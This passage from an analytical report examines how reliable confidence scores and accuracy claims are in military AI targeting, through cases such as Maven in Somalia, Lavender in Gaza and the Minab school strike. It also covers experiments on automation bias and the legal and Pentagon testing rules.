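| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths went with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. Deaths rose by 54, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

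The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from 1 in 7 of 64 strikes (about 9) to 1 in 5 of 153 (about 31). These numbers are small. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference in shares at least this large about one time in four. The records therefore can't establish that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians, let alone that software was the cause.

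The larger difficulty is that American policy changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), American forces then no longer had to be nearly certain that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that they could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas before the person had to be a threat to the United States. The new rules also required less coordination between agencies before a strike. Shabibi's article names the policy change as a factor, along with lower-ranking approval for strikes and greater use of contractors.

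The timing of the increase suggests that the new rules mattered a good deal. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. That is about 45 a year, based on the nine months from April to December. Amnesty counted at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. By Amnesty's figures, the surge began months before the software arrived, and the pace hardly changed in Maven's first year. These figures can't be used to correct Airwars's comparison, because Airwars counts strikes differently and records a larger total.

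Maven could still have contributed. The software is meant to help staff find more targets and strike them sooner, and Shabibi's article notes that a rise in strikes fits that aim. If it did lead to more strikes, the deaths in those strikes would be partly its effect, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. The number of deaths per strike would not show this. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software and, ideally, compare them with similar strikes carried out under the same rules without it.

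*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the Intercept version of the study, says there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair conclusion from these data, and it is much weaker than saying that Maven increased harm. Bot Mutiny reports no reply from the Pentagon. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply did not address the figures for Somalia.

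Even the basic facts about the dead are disputed. When Amnesty investigated strikes in Somalia in 2019, the US military's Africa Command denied that any of its airstrikes had killed or injured a civilian. The Mail & Guardian reported that the command told Amnesty its findings were unlikely because they contradicted intelligence the command couldn't disclose. Experts cited by The Intercept warned that looser targeting standards could lead to more dead civilians being counted as combatants.

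If military records count too many people as fighters, validating a recogniser against them will overstate its accuracy. Suppose software marks 100 people as fighters, 80 of them actually are, and the military records 95 as fighters after the strikes. Measured against that record, the software is 95 percent accurate. If developers recalibrated the scores on it, the scores would be too high by 15 points on average, but a reliability diagram based on the same record would show them as well calibrated.

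During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians, and never released the results of a second review.

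The object recognition was correct, since there was a vehicle. A score of 99 percent for "vehicle" would have been justified whoever was inside. By Barakat's account, the error was treating the vehicle as hostile, and neither a higher nor a better calibrated score would have prevented it.

### Lavender's 90 percent

The most widely quoted accuracy figure from a recent war is for Lavender, a system that did not recognise objects. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It used surveillance data, such as patterns of contacts and phone use, to give each person a rating from 1 to 100. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

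Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked. They found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its use on a large scale.

A random sample is the right way to begin, and several hundred cases are enough for a fairly precise average. With 270 correct out of 300, the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 86 to 93 percent. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, roughly 2,600 to 5,100 would have been marked wrongly. However, sampling error was probably the smallest source of uncertainty.

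The staff had to decide who was affiliated, presumably from intelligence files, since they could hardly question the people in the sample. If those files contained some of the same phone records that Lavender used, the staff and Lavender could make the same mistake, for instance when a phone had passed from a fighter to his brother. If, for example, 60 of the 270 labels counted as correct were actually undecided, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, even with every other case judged correctly.

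Affiliation is also a broad category. One of Abraham's sources said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A check that used the same definition would count identifying such a worker as an operative as correct. Under the law of armed conflict, working for a civil administration that Hamas runs does not by itself make someone a lawful target, so 90 percent accuracy on affiliation does not measure how many people were lawful targets.

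The sample produced one average for everyone above the threshold. As reported, the check did not compare ratings with outcomes, so nobody could tell from it whether a person rated 90 was more likely to be a fighter than a person rated 70. This mattered when the threshold moved, as Abraham's sources said it did. For example, if 20,000 people exceeded the first threshold and 95 percent were correctly marked, and commanders then lowered it and added 17,000 people, of whom 70 percent were correctly marked, the overall accuracy would fall to about 84 percent. To keep the accuracy figure current, the staff would have had to draw a new sample after every threshold change, and also as people moved and exchanged phones.

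The Israeli military disputed the description of the system, saying it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources that contained no list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources said this examination often took about 20 seconds. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders can't determine what the 90 percent measured without the record of the sample check. The figure also doesn't apply to software that labels tanks, which uses different data and makes different errors.

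### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Later reports describe an error in the target data, though people initially speculated that artificial intelligence was to blame.

The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the building from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The American target database still listed the site as a military facility.

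Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the fullest account of what followed in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). One intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why those staff expected this.

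The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, which suggests that an image from around 2019 should have shown the walls and the soccer pitch. The image may have been older than reported, or the changes may have been visible but easy to miss for anyone not looking for a school. Only the full investigation could resolve this.

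None of these accounts mentions a confidence score. The missiles flew to a fixed site that people had selected in advance, so nobody needed a recogniser to find it. If someone had run one on an image taken before the conversion, it might have labelled the site "military compound, 99.9%", and the label would have been correct for that image. A score applies only to what the sensor recorded at the time, so it can't show whether control of the building has changed since.

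The age of the data adds further uncertainty. Suppose a target list contains 1,000 sites, all correctly labelled when analysts added them, and that each year 1 percent of the sites still in military use are converted to something else. After ten years about 904 labels would still be correct, so accuracy would have fallen from 100 percent to about 90 percent without any error by the software. The 1 percent rate is invented, but any rate above zero would lower accuracy over time, while a score stored in the database would stay the same unless someone updated it.

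A fresh image might not have been enough either, because many recognisers built to find military equipment have no class for schools. If the closest class was "building", the label would have been correct but useless, because it would not have identified the building as a school.

Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that more automation might have prevented the attack. Software can compare satellite images of the same place pixel by pixel and detect new walls or entrances. An internet search might also have found the school, which was in Iranian business listings. According to the article, human reviewers would normally look over the targets in the last day or two before a strike and send any anomaly to such software for a closer look. If software compared every site automatically, a person wouldn't have to notice an anomaly first.

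A rough calculation suggests that the idea is practical. If 96 of the 1,000 sites have outdated labels, a check that detects 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the other sites would flag 77 outdated sites and 90 unchanged ones. At ten minutes each, analysts could review all 167 in about 28 hours, which is little work for finding 77 possible mistakes. If the check reacted to every new roof and flagged half of the unchanged sites, the review would take about 88 hours, which is still feasible when planners have several days. In both cases the check would miss 19 outdated sites, so the staff couldn't treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site was still military.

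Albergotti's further claim, that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, is less convincing. In the Vals AI test, Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked this school as a target, even though it was given recent pictures. That test used general-purpose models without a database of older images, so it doesn't refute the case for comparing images over time. But it suggests that a new image and a capable model aren't enough unless someone has tested the model on buildings of this kind.

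Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and they have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by the Los Angeles Times. The report gives no counts of anomalies, false alarms or misses. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

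Simpler measures might have worked too. A link between the two databases would have shown the analyst's 2019 remarks to the people choosing targets. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian protection staff by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

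Albergotti's sources blamed people in March, and the officials spoke of overreliance on AI in September. Both accounts can be true, because people left the record out of date and others then relied on software to detect the error. A United Nations fact-finding mission held the United States responsible, saying the country had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

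In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold their report on the school strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. An official said the investigation was still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions requiring the Pentagon to give lawmakers the report. By early December no release had been reported, so the account of how staff used Maven before the strike still comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

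## How people respond to a displayed score

A displayed score affects an attack only if someone reads it and acts differently because of it. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites the example of two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003. Faults in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems, together with a practice of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to three deaths. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

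Experiments, unlike accidents, can show how common these mistakes are and whether a number on the screen makes them rarer. But most of these experiments have used students or survey respondents instead of soldiers.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Some of the most careful experiments concern a device that helps infantry avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies to identify the wearer as a "friend". If there is no reply, the target is classed as "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

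A soldier gets the same "unknown" signal every time, but the chance that it marks an enemy depends on how many friends' transponders work and on the mix of friends and enemies nearby. Suppose a patrol meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and 80 percent of the friends' transponders work. The device returns "unknown" for all 50 enemies and 10 friends, so 83 percent of the unknowns are enemies. If only 60 percent of the transponders work, the figure falls to 71 percent. If 80 percent work but the patrol meets 10 enemies and 90 friends, it is 36 percent.

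Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 participants decide whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without an automated identification aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants what it was. They measured how well participants separated enemies from friends (sensitivity) and how readily they fired when unsure (response bias). Because the best response bias can be calculated when the mix of targets and the penalties for errors are known, the researchers could tell whether participants relied on the aid too much or too little.

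Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves. Those who knew the true figure relied on the aid more appropriately. People tended to trust an aid they believed to be reliable and to rely on an aid they trusted, but their belief in its reliability alone did not closely predict how much they relied on it.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying an identification aid's reliability, including a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell and a display that showed reliability as a proportion. They also varied whether this information was part of the identification signal or separate from it. The fading graphic helped people tell friend from enemy, and people relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability was part of the signal. This suggests that where and how a score is displayed can matter as well as its value.

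These were laboratory simulations. The Canadian defence programme behind them planned a field test but dropped it because no exercise allowed enough experimental control. The programme explored an exercise in Florida in 2008, but the forward air controllers who made key decisions there were helping to run the event, so they produced no data.

A few related experiments used military personnel. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time, and both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. In another experiment, 22 drone operators worked with either a reliable or an unreliable target identification system, and the two groups did not clearly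 differ in how much they trusted it. With so few participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Knowing about a fault does not always help people correct for it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, studied displays that show where friendly soldiers are. A ten-second delay in the positions hurt performance whether or not participants knew about it. A participant who knew that a position was ten seconds old still couldn't tell where the soldier had gone since. Similarly, an analyst who knows that a recogniser's scores are too high on average still can't tell which labels are wrong.

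### Finding mines with an imperfect recogniser

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested an ATR system more like the others in this report. Seventy people from a Canadian university, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images, and the software drew a box wherever it detected one. The software was right on 83 percent of images at both settings, but it made different errors at each.

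| Setting | Mines boxed, of 50 | Empty images boxed, of 50 | Boxed images with a mine | Unboxed images with a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 | 6 | 87% | 20% |
| More false alarms | 45 | 12 | 79% | 12% |

The last two columns, calculated from the counts, show what a person looking at one image needs to know. The researchers instead told half the participants to expect false alarms on 12 or 24 percent of "the trials". Those were the rates among images without a mine. The rates among all images were 6 and 12 percent, so anyone who took the instruction literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

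Participants who were not told the software's false-alarm rate said "mine" more readily when the software produced more false alarms. Participants who were told the rate behaved almost the same at both false-alarm settings. They also trusted the software somewhat more than the uninformed participants did, even though the information was about its mistakes, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

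The software did not help much either. Students were right on 81 or 82 percent of images with it, compared with 84 percent without it once they had practised. Their accuracy with the software was well below the Army's 2021 claim that people checking software suggestions exceeded 95 percent. But the tasks differ, because the students examined one image at a time, so the software could not save them from searching hundreds of square kilometres.

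### Advice about aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured pictures of aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

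Participants saw a description of the adviser instead of a score. The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. The description of the adviser's competence and the difficulty of the task also affected decisions.

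Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The rates are 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public in the paper's tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text.

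Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, but skill could explain much of the difference. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is close to guessing. Suppose both groups trusted the adviser equally, believing that it was right 70 percent of the time and that its errors were unrelated to their own. A typical member of the public who disagreed with the adviser would do better to switch, because the adviser's answer would have a 68 percent chance of being right. A typical cadet would do better not to switch, because the cadet's own answer would have a 59 percent chance of being right.

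Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. This result is harder to interpret as good calibration, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible in ordinary life, but here the cadets were responding to a claim of reliability that was unrelated to accuracy, much as an operator might respond to an inflated score.

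The comparison is also limited because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. A larger share of the cadets than of the public had a technical education, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### A confidence figure for each case

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) came closer to testing a score displayed for each label than to telling people a system's average reliability. Its 41 participants looked for targets with an aid that was described as an expert or a novice and that gave its confidence as 75, 50 or 25 percent. People were more willing to follow the aid when it was presented as a highly confident expert. This result shows that a stated figure can influence people,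 but whether that influence is good depends on whether the figure is justified.

Showing a confidence score may not improve decisions. One experiment showed people an automated system's predicted accuracy alongside its advice in each case, and the figures had no net effect. When the figure was low, people rejected more of the bad advice, but they also rejected more of the good advice, took longer and found the work more demanding.

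Those effects could cancel out. If 100 labels have a sound score of 0.60, 60 are correct. A reviewer who distrusts low scores and rejects 20 of these labels at random will, on average, discard 12 correct labels and 8 wrong ones. A low score improves the result only if it leads the reviewer to look for other evidence, which takes time. In the same experiment, people used the advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster when the reasoning behind it was more visible. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also reports that feedback intended to correct people's trust did not make their use of automation more accurate.

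People may also rely on scores most when the scores are least reliable. In a virtual-reality experiment, participants judged from camouflage patterns whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy, with an aid that showed its uncertainty. They seemed to rely on the aid more when the soldier was far away and hard to see. This extra reliance is reasonable if the aid has a better sensor, but if it works from the same poor picture, its accuracy is likely to fall too.

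None of these experiments gave one group calibrated scores and another group inflated scores for the same labels. That comparison would come closest to showing how miscalibration affects operators' decisions. An experimenter could take 400 labels, 75 percent of them correct, show half the operators a score of 75 percent for each label and the other half a score of 90 percent, and count the wrong labels each group accepted.

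### Percentages, frequencies, words and sets

*59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion article in War on the Rocks by military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson, describes a hypothetical soldier whose small drone finds three men a kilometre away. His tablet shows a 59 percent chance that they are hostile. Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to treat this figure as a coin toss and others to treat it as near certainty. They compare it with the 2016 American election, when many people took a 30 percent chance of a Trump victory to mean that he could not win.

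The article suggests that the soldier combine the number with his own knowledge, for example of what local fighters wear. But the tablet's figure already reflects the men's location, activity and appearance, so if he raises his estimate because of their clothes, he may be counting the same evidence twice. Neither the article nor most displays address this risk. A display that listed what went into the score would help him avoid it.

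A frequency such as "9 in 10" has an advantage over a percentage because it prompts readers to ask what was counted. A useful answer would be "of the last 400 tank labels with this score in snow, 300 were correct", which also shows how much evidence there is. If nobody has counted outcomes, "9 in 10" is as unfounded as the percentage, and it may sound more like a record of experience.

Verbal bands are quick to read but hide large differences. On the model card in *Trusting AI*, "very likely" covers scores from 80 to 94.9 percent. If the scores are sound, that means between 5 and 20 wrong labels in every 100. A change from 79.9 to 80 percent would also alter the wording, even though the evidence had barely changed. A display could show both the band and the number, but there would be more to read.

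A set such as "tank or personnel carrier" shows which alternatives remain, so a reviewer knows what to look for. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. Unlike fixed-size sets, conformal sets are larger when a case is hard, so their size indicates difficulty. The experiment did not involve military targets, and the intended coverage might not hold in a war.

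Readers can't mistake a score for a probability if the display omits it and shows, for example, only a plain yellow box. But doubtful labels then no longer stand out, and readers may assume someone has already judged every box good enough. Omitting scores could still be the best choice where nobody has checked them against outcomes.

The experiments described here did not vary the number of decimals, so it is unknown whether "89.7 percent" is more persuasive than "90 percent". The extra digit might suggest careful measurement, or a hurried operator might read both as "about ninety". An experiment could settle this by showing the two versions at random, but it would need about 3,000 independent decisions with each version to reliably detect that the decimal raised acceptance of wrong labels from 20 to 23 percent.

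Designers have good reason to drop the decimal from a displayed score. Testers would need about 1.4 million independent labelled cases to establish an accuracy near 89.7 percent to within 0.05 of a percentage point, but only about 3,500 to establish it to within one point. Rounding 89.7 to 90 changes the expected number of errors in 1,000 labels from 103 to 100, which would rarely affect what an operator should do.

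### "Accept, accept, accept"

The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but changed his mind. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

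This testimony concerns one person and comes to the public through Manson and a broadcaster's summary of her interview. It shows that such behaviour can occur in a real targeting unit, but not how common it is or whether his decisions were wrong. If 97 of every 100 detections he saw were correct, accepting them all would have produced three errors per hundred. At the 44 percent precision the Army reported in 2021, it would have produced 56. The summary doesn't show which figure is closer to his case, or whether he saw any scores.

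The account fits experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A person who has accepted 200 correct labels in a row has had little reason to examine the next one closely. Speed probably adds to the problem. Manson says that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock.

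An army could measure how often a reviewer accepts wrong detections by putting 50 detections it knows are wrong into the reviewer's queue during training. If it displayed high scores beside half of them and low scores beside the rest, it could also measure how much the score influenced the reviewer's decisions.

### Letting the score decide how many people check

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose using scores to decide how much human checking each target receives. They wrote the paper at the US Army War College, and West Point hosts it. They worry that in a large war software might detect thousands of potential targets within a short time. If analysts had to inspect each one, vehicles would move or open fire while waiting to be checked.

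In the proposed system, the commander turns a dial to set a tolerance for risk. For each detection, a controller combines that setting with the recogniser's score and chooses one of three procedures. Under maximum human involvement, a person verifies the software's output at every stage, including the identification, the choice of weapon and the check for friendly forces and civilians nearby. Under minimum involvement, the software carries out those steps and a person sees the case only at the final authorisation, which a human handles in all three procedures. Moderate involvement works like the minimum, except that a person steps in if the score or the assessment of collateral risk fails a strict threshold.

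The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a score of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 as half "low" and half "moderate". This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and an assigned level of involvement (0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum). If the four levels were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the weighted average would be 0.5. An average below 0.25 results in minimum involvement and one above 0.75 in maximum, so this target would get moderate involvement.

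Well-calibrated scores can help analysts decide which detections to check first. Suppose ten analysts have 3,000 detections to check, and each detection takes one analyst two minutes. Checking them all would take the team ten hours. If 2,000 detections score 0.98 and 1,000 score 0.70, about 340 labels are wrong, and about 300 of those are in the lower-scoring group. The team could check that group, which contains 88 percent of the errors, in 3 hours 20 minutes.

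However, the proposal depends on those scores staying reliable. The paper treats softmax outputs as probabilities, but it also acknowledges that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with partly hidden ones in winter. Neither the score nor the commander's dial shows the controller that the season has changed. The Air Force program described in the previous section reported about 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time. If the commander were willing to accept high risk, a program like that would receive minimum human involvement.

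Suppose each human check catches 70 percent of the wrong labels that reach it, and the checks are independent.

| Conditions | Labels scored about 0.90 | Wrong labels | Left after the final check only | Left if there is also one earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, scores sound | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar, 25% correct | 1,000 | 750 | 225 | 68 |

Removing the earlier check lets through 21 more errors in familiar conditions and about 157 more in unfamiliar ones. The controller would remove it in both cases because the scores are the same. Moderate involvement would not necessarily help, since a low score is one of its two triggers for human inspection. The final authoriser, who may also have a legal duty to verify the target, would then face far more errors than usual, each shown with a high score. If the high scores made the authoriser less careful, the final check would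 catch fewer than 70 percent of them.

Lowrance and colleagues have not tested their controller and list experiments with it as future work. They also suggest that a later version could learn how many checks to require from whether people had to correct its past decisions. That would introduce selective verification. People make fewer corrections where they check less often, so the controller could wrongly learn that skipping checks is safe.

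The most useful input to add to the design would be a measure of how familiar the conditions are. Like the angle check that Shaya suggests for radar images, it would send unfamiliar cases to an analyst regardless of their scores. This would slow targeting most at the start of a campaign in a new place, when commanders may be least willing to wait.

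## Why scores go unexamined after deployment

An armed force could check whether its recogniser's scores are still reliable by comparing a sample of them with what the labelled objects turned out to be. Among the wars and field tests described above, only the Air Force's missile experiment came close to doing this, and that program was not in service. No treaty explicitly requires the comparison, and much of the Pentagon's published guidance on monitoring fielded software is only advice. Even a programme office that wanted to make the comparison would often lack the records.

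### What the law asks of an attacker

The main treaty text is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Several governments stated when they joined that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon added a comparable presumption to its law of war manual.

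None of these provisions sets a percentage. A score of 0.897 cannot by itself settle whether the attacker has met the legal duty to verify a target, because that duty depends on what the attacker could still find out. Suppose a drone can safely circle for another ten minutes, and a second look would show whether a covered lorry carries launch tubes. Skipping that look could breach the duty even if the system had scored the lorry 0.99 as a launcher. If the lorry seemed about to fire, a commander might lawfully act on a much lower score.

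It is less clear whether the duty extends to the software. One could argue that a commander who relies on a score relies on the recogniser's past performance, so an army that could have checked that performance and didn't has not done everything feasible. The counterargument is that Article 57 applies to the people planning a particular attack, who can't run a test programme beforehand and have to use what their institution gives them.

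On that second reading, the state has the duty to test. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine, when they develop or adopt a new weapon or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use. But lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises people counts as a weapon or method. The article also describes a review at the time of adoption. Many lawyers think a major modification calls for a new review, but a recogniser can become less accurate without being modified, for example because the war moves to a snowy region.

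### Whether a number would discipline judgement

Some military writers, including Reed, want numerical thresholds for machine-supported decisions. The best argument for them is that verbal standards are hard to audit. Officers may disagree about whether 80 percent counts as "near certainty", and after a hundred attacks nobody can say whether the decisions met the standard. A stated standard of 95 percent implies about five errors in a hundred, so twenty errors would show that something was wrong. A written number also makes it harder to relax the standard quietly during a campaign.

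Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, thinks that quantification erodes judgement. The law asks a commander to assess each attack in its context, but a threshold makes it easy to check only whether the score is high enough. Two vehicles might both score 0.96 as launchers, one in empty desert and the other outside a clinic. Both pass a minimum of 0.95, but the one outside the clinic calls for much more checking because a mistake there would probably kill more civilians. The score may also make it look as if somebody has already weighed and accepted the remaining 4 percent of doubt.

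Legal doubt is not always based on frequencies. A commander may hesitate because an informant has lied before or because the vehicle is behaving oddly, and there may be no set of similar past cases from which to calculate a percentage. Supporters of thresholds can answer that officers' hunches are fallible too and leave no record to check.

Using a threshold only as a minimum, as suggested earlier, avoids part of this objection. Testing would be needed to show whether hurried staff would keep using it that way, and the case of the targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" gives some reason to doubt it.

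The case for thresholds also depends on comparing scores with outcomes after deployment. If nobody has done this in the current theatre of war, a minimum score of 0.95 looks strict, but nobody knows what error rate it permits. The critics then have the better argument, because the threshold makes a decision look rigorous without making it so.

### What the test rules require

Pentagon directives, instructions and manuals are binding on the department's organisations, but much of the detailed public material on monitoring is in guidebooks, which are advisory. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), for example, is for government teams that test systems during development, and disregarding one of its recommendations does not in itself break a rule.

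The guidebook's advice on monitoring is sensible and fairly demanding. It warns that a model's performance tends to change when its surroundings change, an adversary adapts or forces use it for a new mission. It advises test teams to keep measuring performance on updated data and to investigate any change. When developers deliberately alter a model, the teams may need new test data, revalidation and renewed certification under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The guidebook also says that programmes that would normally disband their test teams after fielding a system should keep them.

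The guidebook's advice on measuring classifiers is less helpful for checking confidence scores. It sorts results into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. According to the guidebook, these outcomes "are typically all that will be measured". Testers can use the four counts to calculate accuracy, precision and recall (the share of tanks found). They can't use them to measure calibration, because a correct tank label counts as one true positive whether its score was 0.55 or 0.99. The section on classification metrics includes no calibration measure. The guidebook does list "calibrated trust" as something to test, but that concerns how far operators rely on a system.

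The guidebook describes methods that detect drift by comparing recent inputs with the development data. They are attractive because they need no ground truth. Such a comparison would probably reveal snow in the images, but not the launchers hidden under tarpaulins in the earlier example. Used alone, it would not show how often labels with a score of 0.897 were right.

The binding rules are the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, and its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. A requirement to compare scores with outcomes would bind programmes if it were in either document, but not if it were only in the guidebook.

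The directive aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the directive requires reviews before a programme begins and again before fielding. Testers must also account for whether a person or a monitoring program can stop a system that behaves in an unexpected or harmful way. This protects against visible malfunctions, but a recogniser with inflated scores may show none, since it still draws boxes and displays percentages as designed.

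A recogniser that only marks boxes for analysts may also fall outside a directive about weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, and concludes that this would require a new definition. If the Pentagon adopted such a definition, the directive might cover software such as Maven's recognition models even where people make every later decision.

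Instruction 5000.61, another binding rule, requires the military services to verify, validate and accredit the models they use, which means formally confirming that each is fit for its purpose. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the services had published no procedures or standards for doing this with machine learning models. A programme could therefore be required to validate its recogniser without official guidance on whether that included the scores.

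The Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, from 2021, also encourage real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led a recent audit of them, said they come from a memo rather than a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She said the tenets weren't rules, though people building the software understood them to be important.

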